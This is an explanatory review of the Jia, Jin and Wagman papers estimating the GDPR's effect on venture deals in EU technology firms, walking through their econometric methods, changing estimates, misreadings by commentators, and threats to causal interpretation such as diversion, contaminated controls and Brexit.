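# Jia, Jin and Wagman's studies of the GDPR and venture investment in EU technology firms

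## What did the researchers set out to measure, and how?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, and regulators have enforced it since 25 May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after that date, technology ventures in the EU closed fewer investment deals relative to ventures elsewhere. Their first papers also found a relative drop in deal size. Critics of the EU's 2024 AI Act have cited the finding of fewer deals as a warning.

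Jia did the early work as a doctoral student in finance at the Illinois Institute of Technology, where Wagman also worked before moving to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Jin is an economist at the University of Maryland and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates working papers before peer review. The papers, by date:

- November 2018: Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared EU with US ventures over fifteen months.
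- December 2019: Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019), in *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, looked at whether distant investors had retreated further than nearby ones.
- January 2021: Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, summarised both lines of work for a general readership.
- March 2021: Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, extended the 2018 paper for the journal *Marketing Science*, with a longer run of data and a second benchmark drawn from the rest of the world.
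- June 2025: Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, reworked the 2019 paper around US investors in Europe. Mario Leccese of Boston University joined as an author.
- The current version of that follow-up: Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, kept the title but redesigned the study to compare industries that depend more and less on data. Yongjang Kyle Seo is now an author and Jia no longer is.

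### What the GDPR requires, and from when

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including location data and online identifiers. A company needs a lawful basis before it collects or uses such data. The best-known basis is consent, which the person must give freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Two of the five other bases matter a good deal to a start-up. The company may need the data to carry out a contract with the person, or it may have a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. Jia and colleagues therefore described a stricter law than the one the EU passed when they wrote in 2018 that the GDPR mandates opt-in consent for each type of data.

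They also list duties that apply whatever a company's lawful basis for processing personal data. People can obtain the data a company holds on them and ask the company to erase it, and companies must give notice of data breaches.

For the more serious violations of the GDPR, national authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a venture with little revenue is therefore €20 million, although authorities must keep each fine proportionate. A company in California must also comply if it sells to people in the EU or tracks their behaviour there, which matters for any study that uses American ventures as its benchmark.

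All the papers use two dates. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016. According to the European Commission's *Legal framework of EU data protection*, it entered into force that May but has applied only since 25 May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman call the 2016 adoption "enactment" and the 2018 date "rollout". An older data protection directive stayed in place until the rollout, so their estimates concern a switch from one privacy law to a more demanding one.

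### Why a privacy law might put investors off

A young company usually raises money in rounds. Investors put in cash, typically in exchange for shares, and the papers count each round as one venture deal. The earliest money is often "seed" funding from angels, individuals who invest their own money. Venture capital funds tend to take over in later rounds, which are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). Two or more investors who fund the same round form a syndicate. The lead investor usually invests the most and, as Jia and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper, does much of the due diligence (the checks on the company before anyone signs).

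The GDPR could affect this process in several ways, most obviously through cost. A venture that relies on personal data has to pay for compliance and may earn less from the data afterwards. In *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Jia singled out consumer-facing businesses built on data as especially exposed.

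Uncertainty about the law may have mattered as much as the cost of complying with it. Much of the GDPR consists of general principles that courts had not yet interpreted in 2018. A company might not know, for example, whether it could rely on legitimate interest for its direct marketing or had to ask every customer for consent. Authorities in different member states might also enforce the same rule differently. An investor considering such a company would have to guess whether its product was legal and what a redesign would cost.

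Small ventures also depend on the rules of large platforms. If a start-up distributes an app through Apple or buys advertising from Facebook, the platform's compliance choices affect the start-up's liabilities. Many platforms announced those choices only around the GDPR's rollout, and Jia and colleagues note in the 2025 follow-up that some then revised them. Facebook told businesses that each was responsible for its own compliance.

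All of this adds to the work of due diligence, probably more for an investor in Boston than for one in Berlin, who knows the local regulator and can visit the company. This difference motivated the 2019 and 2025 papers. A distant investor might decide not to invest, or might join a syndicate led by a European investor.

These explanations are plausible conjectures. The databases record only the rounds that closed, not which offers investors turned down or why. The effect could also be the opposite over a longer period. Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that data regulation might encourage new kinds of innovation.

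### Difference-in-differences

The papers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a control group. Counting EU deals before and after May 2018 would show little about the GDPR's effect, because venture markets also rise and fall with interest rates, share prices and fashion.

Suppose EU ventures close 100 deals in the months before the law and 90 in the months after, while US ventures go from 100 to 110. If EU deals had kept pace with American ones, there would have been 110. The actual figure of 90 is about 18% lower (90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.82), so a researcher would report an 18% fall relative to the US, even though the EU lost only 10% of its deals. The rest of the gap comes from American growth. Every relative estimate in these papers works the same way, so "an 18% reduction" does not mean that 18%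 of Europe's deals disappeared.

The calculation relies on the assumption that, without the GDPR, deals on both sides of the Atlantic would have followed similar trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can run a pre-trend test, which checks whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy began. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but some other event could still have affected only one side at about the same time as the law.

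### The 2018 study in detail

For the first paper, Jia and colleagues took their data on venture deals from Crunchbase, a commercial database that tracks start-ups and their funding. The data run from July 2017 to September 2018 and cover roughly four months after the GDPR's rollout. The paper was a very early look at the law's effects, released by mid-November 2018.

The sample contains 21,726 deals. About a fifth lack either the amount raised or the type of funding, leaving 17,192 for the analysis of deal size (5,369 in the EU and 11,823 in the US). The median deal was $1.42 million in the EU and $3 million in the US, but a few very large rounds raised the average to about $22 million in both.

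To study the overall level of investment, the researchers grouped the deals by state, industry category and week. The states were 24 EU member states, including the United Kingdom, which had not yet left, and 51 US states, counting the District of Columbia. The two industry categories were healthcare and finance combined, and all other technology. Over 67 weeks, this gives 75 × 2 × 67 = 10,050 observations, one for each combination of state, category and week. At least half of the observations contain no deals, and the average is just over two deals per observation.

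The main equation is:

y(s,c,t) = α(s) + α(c) + α(t) + δX(s,t) + βGDPR(s,c,t) + ε(s,c,t)

The letters s, c and t stand for the state, the category and the week. On the left, y is the outcome in that cell, either the number of deals or the total dollars raised. The terms on the right do the following work:

- α(s), α(c) and α(t) are fixed effects, which means a separate constant for every state, category and week. The state constants absorb lasting differences, such as California having a far larger venture market than Slovenia. The week constants absorb whatever moved both continents together, such as a quiet August.
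- X(s,t) holds economic conditions that change over time: unemployment, consumer prices and interest rates by month, and GDP by quarter. The coefficients δ measure how investment varies with them.
- GDPR(s,c,t) equals 1 for an EU state after 25 May 2018 and 0 in every other case.
- β is the number the authors are after. With the fixed effects and economic conditions accounted for, it captures how far EU investment departed from the American path once the law applied.
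- ε(s,c,t) is the error, the part of the outcome that the other terms leave unexplained.

The authors cluster the errors by state when estimating the precision of β. Each state supplies 134 observations, but they are not independent, since a slump in French venture funding is likely to last for more than a week and affect both categories. Clustering allows for that and generally widens the margin of error. Their own reason for choosing the state as the unit is that exposure to the law varies by country, because national authorities enforce the GDPR and a company deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment.

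They fit three kinds of model because the outcomes are distributed differently. Deal counts are whole numbers with many zeros, for which a Poisson model is a standard choice. Its coefficients describe proportional changes, so a β of −0.20 corresponds to a fall of about 18%, as in the worked example above.

Total dollars per cell are also often zero, but here Jia, Jin and Wagman use a Tobit model because Crunchbase shows only completed deals. A zero could mean that investors were about to sign or that they had no interest, and the data cannot distinguish the two. A Tobit model treats zero as a floor that hides these differences in underlying demand. Because one very large round can dominate a cell's total, they also run a version that caps the weekly total at $175 million, the 95th percentile across cells.

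Jia, Jin and Wagman use a different equation for dollars per deal, with one observation for each of the 17,192 deals. The amount is always positive but very skewed, so the researchers take its logarithm to stop the largest rounds from dominating the result. This log-linear model keeps the constants for state, category and week and adds the type of funding, the type of investor and the age of the company. The researchers report the coefficient directly as a percentage, which is a good approximation for small changes but exaggerates large falls. For example, a coefficient of −0.40 implies a drop of about 33%, not 40%.

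The researchers measured total dollars invested, the number of deals and the size of deals, because a drop in the total could come from fewer companies finding investors or from the same number of companies raising less.

To test for pre-trends, Jia, Jin and Wagman ran the same equations on data from before the GDPR's rollout and checked whether the EU had diverged from the US in any quarter. They found no statistically significant divergence at the 10% level, though a few tests came close, which they attributed to investors reacting a few weeks early.

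Jia and colleagues date the GDPR's effect to its rollout in May 2018, although companies had been able to read the law since 2016 and investors could have reacted two years before the rollout. They chose the later date because the law's practical meaning became clear so late. In January 2018 the software firm SafeDK found that more than half of mobile apps were not ready for it. Apple, Facebook, Google and Shopify set out changes for app developers, advertisers and merchants shortly before 25 May. Some investors may have responded to those announcements rather than to the legal deadline, so the researchers repeated the analysis without May.

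The argument is reasonable, but the 2018 data could not test it because they begin more than a year after the GDPR's enactment. Any investor who had already pulled out of Europe in 2016 would be part of the "before" period. Testing for an earlier reaction required the longer dataset used in the *Marketing Science* article, which starts in January 2014, according to INFORMS.

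## How large was the fall, and how did the estimates change?

In every version of the research, EU ventures closed fewer deals after the GDPR's rollout relative to a control group. The estimated fall for all deals rose from 17.6% in 2018 to 26.1% in 2021, and it is around 20% in the later work on US investors. The estimates for deal size changed much more. In the first papers, EU deals shrank by about a third, whereas the June 2025 results imply that the average deal did not shrink.

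| Version | Period | Control group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | July 2017 – September 2018 | US ventures | Weekly deals | −17.6% |
| | | | Dollars per deal | −39.6% as published, −32.7% converted exactly |
| | | | Total dollars | −26.5% as published, −23.3% converted exactly |
| December 2019 | January 2014 – June 2019 | US ventures | Monthly deals with a foreign lead investor | −22.2% |
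| | | | Dollars per deal, same group | −41.9% |
| March 2021 | January 2014 – April 2019 | US ventures (similar result against the rest of the world) | Monthly deals | −26.1% |
| June 2025 | January 2014 – December 2019 | US ventures with an EU lead investor | Monthly deals with a US lead investor | −20.6% |
| | | | Total dollars, same group | −13.2% |
| Revised version | 2014 – 2019 | Less data-exposed industries, and the US | Rounds with US investors and no EU investors | −19.2% |

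### The 2018 estimates

The 2018 coefficient for the number of weekly EU deals is −0.194, which means that deals fell by 17.6% relative to the US (e^(−0.194) ≈ 0.824). The standard error of 0.070 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 28%, which includes the later estimate of 26.1%. The estimated fall grew to 22.8% when Jia and colleagues left out May 2018, and shrank to 9.1% when they used an ordinary linear regression instead of a Poisson model. The 9.1% estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

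Jia, Jin and Wagman reported the deal-size coefficient of −0.396 directly as a 39.6% decrease. The exact conversion is a 32.7% decrease (e^(−0.396) ≈ 0.673).

The fall in total dollars is harder to estimate. The Tobit model gives a fall of $13.90 million per state, industry category and week, but only $3.38 million when the largest weekly totals are capped. EU ventures raised an average of $38 million per state, category and week, so the uncapped estimate is more than a third of the average and the capped one is less than a tenth. A small number of very large rounds must account for most of the difference.

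Soon after the paper came out, ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, said that venture capital for EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent" since the GDPR took effect. ITIF combined the two published percentages. With 18% fewer deals, each 40% smaller, 0.82 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49 of the money remains. The exact conversions give 0.824 × 0.673 ≈ 0.55, a fall of about 45%.

Even 45% is probably too high for total investment. The deal-size regression weights every deal equally, so it describes a typical deal, while the total depends heavily on the few biggest ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman also estimated total dollars directly and reported a 26.5% fall, just over half of ITIF's figure. The 26.5% is itself an unconverted log coefficient, and the exact conversion gives 23.3%. Neither number can be read strictly as a percentage change, because more than half of the observations are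 zero and they had to add one dollar to each total before taking logarithms.

ITIF also put the loss at more than $4 billion a year. It seems to have multiplied $3.38 million by 24 states and 52 weeks, which gives $4.2 billion but would leave out one of the two industry categories. Including both gives $8.4 billion. EU ventures in the sample raised about $95 billion a year, so neither figure is close to half of the total. All of these are falls relative to the US, which ITIF didn't mention in its headline.

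Jia and colleagues then split the results by the age of the venture. The number of deals fell by 19.0% for ventures up to three years old and by 29.5% for those over nine, with no significant change in between. Deal size fell most among ventures aged six to nine (77.3% as published, 53.8% converted exactly) and did not change significantly for the oldest group. The authors suggest that deals in the middle groups are too sporadic to give a steady picture. They emphasise the youngest ventures in their conclusions, but the 2018 results alone don't show that young companies suffered most.

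Jia, Jin and Wagman also found similar falls in the number of deals for healthcare and finance (18.9%) and for all other technology (17.0%). This surprised them, because American companies in healthcare and finance already had to follow fairly strict privacy laws.

### The job-loss estimate

In the 2018 paper, Jia and colleagues also estimated that EU ventures up to three years old lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs a year, or 4.1% to 11.2% of their employment. They first estimated how much investment these ventures had lost in the four months after the rollout. They then divided this by the amount a young venture raises per employee per year, which they put at between $123,000 and $1.02 million, and scaled the result up to a full year.

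The range is wide mainly because Crunchbase gives staff numbers in broad bands, such as 10 to 50. The authors call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They could not tell whether investors had pulled out or were only waiting, or whether the people affected found other work. They also did not subtract any jobs that the GDPR created, for instance in compliance.

The arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake. The calculation starts from a loss of $1,217.70 million, which is exactly $0.902 million (the estimated weekly loss per state) × 75 states × 18 weeks, but 51 of those states are American and only 24 are in the EU. With 24 states, the loss is about $390 million and the range drops to roughly 1,150 to 9,500 jobs.

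The other method multiplies the number of EU deals by their average size and gives an estimate of 4,705 to 38,931 jobs. It avoids the problem with the states but relies on a 27.1% fall in deal size that is significant only at the 10% level. The job figures from both methods are much weaker evidence than the deal counts.

### The 2021 article

For the *Marketing Science* article, the authors added VentureXpert, a Thomson Reuters database with better coverage of venture capital funds, and extended the study period to January 2014 through April 2019. The data now covered more than two years before the GDPR's enactment and almost a year after its rollout. According to Jia and colleagues' January 2021 summary, the new rest-of-world control group consists mainly of ventures in Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

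The number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US, and the comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. This makes it less likely that the 2018 finding reflected only an American boom. The authors had changed the data, the length of the baseline and the unit of time, so the increase in the estimate from 17.6% to 26.1% does not mean that the effect grew over time.

INFORMS lists larger falls for the ventures that one would expect the law to affect most:

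- about 31% for data-related ventures, relative to both control groups
- 34% for early-stage deals, relative to the US
- 30.3% for ventures up to three years old

The longer dataset also covers the two years between enactment and rollout. In its abstract, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* describes the effects in that period as "considerably lesser". However, Wagman said in the INFORMS release that deals for consumer-facing ventures had already fallen significantly before May 2018, while deals for business-facing ventures fell only after the rollout. The effects were larger in the first six months after the rollout than in the following six.

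The abstract also mentions a fall in the amounts raised, but the percentages INFORMS published are all for the number of deals. Press reports used another figure, 36%, which appears in neither the abstract nor the release. It seems to come from *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger. *Academic report*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, then repeated the figure and credited AdExchanger.

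AdExchanger does not explain whether the 36% refers to deals or dollars. It also reports that the number of EU investments fell by about a third, and that total EU investment stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere grew by 50%. A flat total against 50% growth is a relative fall of 33% (1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67), so 36% might be a more precise version of that comparison. If so, European start-ups did not receive 36% less money than before, though readers of the IAPP item would probably assume they did.

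European start-ups working on privacy and security received 50% more investments per month after the GDPR, AdExchanger reports, while comparable ventures elsewhere saw a smaller rise. Wagman called this a possible long-term counterweight. The increase fits the idea that regulation creates demand for new products, but the sector was too small to make up for the losses in others.

### Where the investors were based

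In the December 2019 draft of the follow-up, Jia and colleagues sorted EU deals by the home of the lead investor and compared each group with its American equivalent:

| Lead investor's home | Number of deals | Dollars per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | −22.2% | −41.9% |
| Another EU member state | −15.8% | −35.8% |
| The same member state | −12.1% | −28.1% |

Both falls grow with distance, as one would expect if due diligence had become harder for outsiders. The same draft contained evidence that investors were less likely to return to EU ventures they had already backed. In their January 2021 summary, Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated a 31.7% drop in previous lead investors continuing to lead and a 17.8% drop in first funding rounds for EU ventures.

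By June 2025, Jia and colleagues had narrowed the study to the EU and the US and extended it to the end of 2019. They reported 20.63% fewer deals led by US investors in the EU and 13.15% fewer dollars in those deals. The comparison group includes only US ventures that had an EU lead investor, so some of the relative fall could come from Europeans leading more rounds in America.

The baseline also differs from the one in 2018. Because the model has separate terms for the periods after enactment and after rollout, the rollout estimate measures the change since before April 2016. Between enactment and rollout, US-led deals in the EU rose slightly in relative terms, though not significantly. The fall is about 27% when measured from that period instead.

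Deals led by EU investors fell by an estimated 12.98% in number and 4.50% in dollars, both significant only at the 10% level. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore reported no statistically significant decline for EU investors. That is a little too strong, because European investors also seem to have pulled back, though by less. In rounds where every investor was European, the number of deals fell by 8.79%, which is significant at the 5% level.

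The fall in US-led deals was larger for data-related ventures (about 25%) than for others (about 15%). It was also larger for ventures that had never raised money than for those with an investor who already knew them.

Jia and colleagues estimate that the EU lost $1.58 billion a year in deals with US participation. They applied a 10% fall in dollars invested to an average of $55 million per EU state per month, then multiplied the resulting $5.5 million by 24 states and 12 months. That fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so the annual total is quite uncertain.

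The effect also faded. The number of EU deals involving US investors was down by as much as 26% during the first ten months after the rollout, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. Jia, Jin and Wagman interpret this as partial adaptation, and it is consistent with the 2021 finding of larger effects in the first six months. The 2019 draft and the June 2025 version both report a sample of 97,717 deals, even though the 2025 version covers six more months. Either the authors forgot to update the number or the final months contain less data than the stated period suggests.

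Investors may have adapted partly by syndicating deals. The number of rounds in which US investors joined a European lead investor rose by about 10%, which makes sense if they wanted a partner who understood the local rules. Jia, Jin and Wagman also report that joint EU–US deals became 37 percentage points more likely, and the NBER summary repeats this figure, but their own table doesn't support it. The coefficient is 0.206 in a probit model (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes), and a coefficient of that size can raise a probability by at most about 8 percentage points. Syndication probably increased, but by much less than they report.

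### Did deals get smaller?

The June 2025 results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the average EU deal shrank. Relative to the control group, the number of US-led deals fell by 20.63% and the dollars invested in them by only 13.15%, so the average US-led deal grew by about 9% (0.8685 ÷ 0.7937 ≈ 1.09). By the same calculation, the average EU-led deal grew by about 10%. In all five investor groupings tested, the number of deals fell by a larger percentage than the dollars invested.

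In the 2019 draft, by contrast, dollars per deal fell by 28% to 42%. Some of the gap could come from missing data. Almost 33,000 Crunchbase deals have no dollar amount, and many of these count towards the number of deals but not the total invested. The gap could also arise if typical deals became smaller while a few very large rounds kept the average up.

The June 2025 version does, however, find that deals became smaller on average in one group. Among syndicated rounds led by US investors, the number of deals fell by about 5% and the dollars invested by about 18%. Overall, the evidence that the GDPR made European deals much smaller is far weaker than the evidence that there were fewer of them. Anyone who quotes the 39.6% from 2018 should at least mention the later results.

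### The triple difference

In the revised follow-up, Jin, Leccese and colleagues replaced the comparison between the EU and US with a triple difference. This adds a comparison between industries that are more and less exposed to data regulation:

effect = (change in exposed EU industries − change in less exposed EU industries) − (change in exposed US industries − change in less exposed US industries)

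Suppose that exposed and less exposed industries each start with 100 deals in both the EU and the US. After the rollout, exposed industries in the EU have 72 deals and less exposed ones have 90, so the exposed industries have done 20% worse (72 ÷ 90 = 0.80). In the US, both types of industry grow to 120, so there is no gap, and the triple difference is a 20% relative fall. This method removes the effect of a slump that hits every European industry equally, which an ordinary difference-in-differences between the EU and US can't do. It also removes the effect of a worldwide loss of interest in data-heavy businesses.

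With this method, Jia, Jin and Wagman found a 19.2% relative decline in rounds that involved US investors but no EU investors. They also shifted their emphasis from the amount of American money in Europe to the role of American investors there. Established US investors became less likely to lead syndicates or invest alone in the exposed European industries, and lead investors in completed rounds were closer to the ventures they funded.

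The revision probably dates from 2026, but the evidence is weak. The NBER still files it under the 2025 paper's number and gives no revision date. The NBER's September 2025 summary describes the June results, and the economics index IDEAS still listed the version by Jia and colleagues in May 2026, though such indexes can be slow to update.

The revised 19.2% is almost identical to the 19.3% drop in EU deals with only US investors that the authors found in June 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The June figure compares the EU with the US across all industries, while the revised 19.2% measures how much worse exposed industries did than less exposed ones. If the GDPR also discouraged investment in the less exposed industries, the triple difference would miss that part of the effect, so it can't replace the 26.1% from 2021 as an estimate of how far EU venture deals fell overall.

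## Did the GDPR cause the fall?

The GDPR probably caused part of the relative fall in EU venture deals, but it is hard to say how much. The estimates use ventures outside the EU to show what would have happened without the law, and those ventures may be a poor guide. Johnson (2023) reviewed the GDPR literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and raised two of the main objections, that the law also affects companies outside Europe and that some other shock could have hit the EU at about the same time. Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that investment might have moved to the US. The concerns below about clustering and late data come from the studies' design rather than from published criticism.

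### Did the money move to America?

In the earlier example, EU deals fell from 100 to 90 while US deals rose from 100 to 110. If the ten deals the EU lost went to the US, and both regions would otherwise have stayed at 100, the law reduced EU deals by 10%. But the method gives a reduction of 18%, because each diverted deal lowers the EU count and raises the US count.

Jia and colleagues conceded that this could inflate their estimate. They added that the estimate could be too low if investors had instead become reluctant to fund companies anywhere.

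The distortion should be smaller in practice than in the example because the US market is larger. The 2018 sample has roughly 6,900 EU deals and 14,800 US deals, so a given number of diverted deals raises the US count by a smaller percentage. If every lost EU deal had moved to the US, the true fall in Europe would be about 13% instead of the published 17.6% (0.873 ÷ 1.059 ≈ 0.824). Complete diversion is unlikely, so diversion alone can't account for the result.

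The 2021 comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar estimate, so diversion could explain much of the fall only if money had moved to countries such as China, India and Israel in about the same proportion as to the US. A deal that moves from the EU to the US is still a loss to the EU, even if worldwide investment stays the same.

### American companies had to comply too

The second problem with the control group is that the GDPR may also have made it harder for American ventures with European customers to raise money, in which case the gap between the EU and the US would understate the effect rather than overstate it.

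There is some evidence that the GDPR also affected American firms. Kircher and Förderer (2021), in *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups?*, compared American app start-ups with American start-ups that the GDPR did not affect. The app companies raised less venture capital after the GDPR and were more likely to close, although Johnson describes both effects as small. Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the EU's share of sales fell by 8% among data-intensive US firms.

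A study of web traffic shows how much the choice of control group can matter. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver first compared EU traffic to a set of websites in 2018 with traffic to the same sites in 2017, and estimated that recorded page views fell by 11.7% after the GDPR. When they used North American users as the control group, the estimate dropped to 8.1% in one model and 5.4% in another. They interpret the smaller estimates as a sign that websites changed their practices for Americans too, and mention the 2021 venture article as one of several studies with the same weakness.

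That interpretation is plausible, but web traffic may also have dipped on both continents for an unrelated reason. The online revenue results are also less consistent. The original estimate was a 13.3% fall, and the two models with North American users gave falls of 5.6% and 13.9%.

Diversion makes the venture estimates too large, while contamination makes them too small. They may partly cancel out, but it isn't possible to tell from the data on completed deals which is stronger.

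### What else happened in 2018?

Johnson warns that a large economic shock specific to the EU after May 2018 would bias many studies of the GDPR. Several events could have made the EU and US markets diverge. Britain was negotiating its exit from the EU, a large cut in US corporate tax had taken effect in January 2018, and very large funds were becoming more important in American venture capital. Jia and colleagues cite a count of 137 US venture funds above $1 billion since 2013, compared with 11 in the EU.

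Statistical significance does little to rule out a Europe-wide slump as the cause. The standard errors are clustered by state, which does not account for a slump that hits France, Germany and Spain together. The GDPR took effect in all 24 EU countries in the sample on the same day, so the data cover only one policy change. If Europe-wide shocks are common in venture markets, the true margin of error is wider than the published one.

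If a boom confined to the US explained the gap, the gap should have been smaller when Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the EU with the rest of the world instead, and it wasn't. According to AdExchanger, the average number of monthly deals rose only slightly in the US and the rest of the world, while total investment there grew by half. Growth outside the EU could therefore explain much of the gap in dollars but little of the gap in the number of deals.

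Brexit is a European event, so using a different benchmark outside Europe doesn't separate its effects from the GDPR's. The best evidence for separating them comes from differences within the EU. The 2021 article found a larger fall for data-related ventures, as one would expect if a data law was responsible. Johnson also reports larger effects in countries whose data regulators had a reputation for strictness. This reputation was measured by a survey in which companies rated their own national regulator, with Germany and Sweden among the strictest and Greece and Bulgaria among the most lenient. A general European slump would not obviously follow that pattern, and the pattern remains when researchers account for income per person. However, the survey dates from 2008, a decade before the GDPR's rollout.

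The triple difference that Jin, Leccese and colleagues used in the revised follow-up is probably the best reply. It still shows a relative fall of 19.2% after removing any shock common to all European industries. A shock that affected only data-heavy industries on one side of the Atlantic would still distort the estimate. For instance, American investors might have become especially keen on data-heavy companies at home.

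In the 2018 results, deals in healthcare and finance fell about as much as in the rest of technology. This complicates the argument that the GDPR caused the fall, because the US already had privacy rules for these two industries. Jia and colleagues responded that the GDPR is stricter than those rules. For example, the US law on financial data lets companies collect it by default and gives customers a limited right to opt out. They also suggested that the GDPR might have changed the whole technology sector.

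In the 2021 article, by contrast, healthcare and finance were among the industries with the largest falls. Johnson considers this consistent with a GDPR effect because the law gives health data extra protection. Both explanations are reasonable, but if equal falls and larger falls both count as support for a GDPR effect, neither is strong evidence for it.

### Late data and a short window

The missing amounts in the 2018 sample weaken the estimates of deal size, but the deal counts use the full sample.

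Late reporting is a bigger concern for the counts. Databases of this kind often record a funding round weeks or months after it closes, and Jia and colleagues compiled their data around 1 October 2018, within days of the end of the study period. If Crunchbase recorded European rounds more slowly than American ones, the latest months would show a fall in Europe that never happened. An equal delay on both continents would matter little, because the model compares them week by week. The 2018 paper does not test whether the delays differed.

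Late reporting of deals is an unlikely explanation for the fall. If missing deals had caused it, the estimated fall should have shrunk as those deals were added to the data, but it grew in the 2021 article. The effects in that article were also largest soon after the rollout, whereas late reporting would make the most recent months look worst.

The model adjusts for economic conditions, but some official statistics were also late. The authors had no figures yet for prices and unemployment in August and September 2018, or for GDP in the third quarter, so they extrapolated from average growth in 2016 and 2017. This made the adjustment partly guesswork in the months that mattered most. Germany's economy shrank in the third quarter, which the extrapolated figures would have missed, but one weak quarter probably can't account for a fall of 17.6%.

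The pre-trend tests are more reassuring for the number of deals than for the dollars invested. Their p-values give the probability of a divergence at least as large as the observed one if the EU and US had been moving alike, so a low value is a warning. The p-value is 0.585 in the main model for deal counts and 0.101, just above the usual 10% threshold, for total dollars with the largest weeks capped. The authors attributed such near misses to investors who reacted a few weeks early. But leaving out May raises the value only to 0.142, so an early reaction that month explains at most part of the low value.

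The early fall in deals for consumer-facing ventures, which Wagman reported in 2021, is similarly ambiguous. Investors may have anticipated the law, or the decline may have begun for another reason.

Four months of data after the rollout also could not show whether investors had abandoned deals or only postponed them. Data through the end of 2019 suggest that they did more than postpone, since Jia and colleagues found a relative fall of about 21% in US-led EU deals. The larger effect in the first months makes sense if investors at first feared large fines. In the summer of 2018 they could not have known that, as Johnson notes, most of the GDPR fines published by September 2022 would be for €10,000 or less.

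### Who funded the research?

Jia and Wagman both received support for the 2018 paper from the NET Institute, which funds research on network industries. Wagman also received support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy organisation. Both men acknowledge Data Catalyst in the June 2025 paper. The acknowledgements don't list either organisation's funders.

Funders can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers get publicity, even if they never alter the estimates. Independent confirmation is therefore desirable, and readers should know about the funding when they see the results in a policy debate. But the funding is not evidence that the estimates are wrong, and sceptics can check the calculations using the replication files that the journal provides for *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*.

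### Other studies of venture investment

Two master's theses from 2025 tested the GDPR's effect on venture investment with different data and reached different conclusions. Min (2025), in *Data Governance and Digital Development*, compared 19 countries under the GDPR with the US, Canada, Australia, Japan and Switzerland from 2015 to 2019. Venture investment in information and communication technology fell by 0.017% of GDP relative to those five countries. Min describes this as a 47% contraction, because the sample average was 0.036% of GDP. The estimate stayed the same when Min excluded the UK, which counts against Brexit as the explanation.

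The 47% is not a reliable measure of the GDPR's effect, however. Min measures changes in percentage points, which is a problem when the countries start from very different levels. If venture investment is 0.10% of GDP in one country and 0.02% in another, and both figures grow by a fifth, the first rises by 0.020 points and the second by 0.004. The method would show a relative fall of 0.016 points in the second country, almost exactly Min's result, although both markets grew at the same rate. Investment in the control group did rise substantially after 2018. Min also had only 120 observations and filled some gaps in the data by interpolation.

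Desmet (2025), in *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, used data from 2014 to 2020 on AI patents, publications and venture investment in AI and data start-ups, among other outcomes. One method was a synthetic control, which builds a benchmark from a weighted mix of countries that the law didn't cover and that had followed a similar path before it. Most of the estimated effects were negative but not statistically significant. They became larger and significant when Desmet accounted for countries' technological capabilities and governance. These results don't contradict the earlier work, since a real effect can be missed when estimates are imprecise, but they don't confirm it either.

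### Profits, apps and new companies

Research on other outcomes indirectly supports the view that the GDPR caused the fall. If the GDPR made small technology companies less profitable, investors would have had good reason to avoid them.

Chen, Frey and Presidente used funding from the bank Citi to study almost 700,000 companies in 61 countries for *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). They treated a company as more exposed to the GDPR if its industry in its country sold a larger share of its output to the EU in 2010. After 2018, exposed companies' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. The larger fall in profits suggests that compliance costs mattered more than lost customers. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large ones saw no significant change.

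This fits the venture results well, but the study has a similar weakness. Its measure of exposure captures dependence on European customers, so weak demand in Europe would hurt the same companies. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with false start dates and found no earlier effect, which makes a long-running trend less likely but doesn't rule out a new shock in 2018. The sample also contains only companies with patents and under-represents young and small ones.

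Comparing sectors within a single country avoids the problem of a Europe-wide shock. Koutroumpis and colleagues did this for the UK. According to Johnson's summary, they found that sectors that attracted more scrutiny from the data regulator had 12% less market entry and 13% more exit. But regulators don't choose their targets at random, so a sector under scrutiny may have had other troubles.

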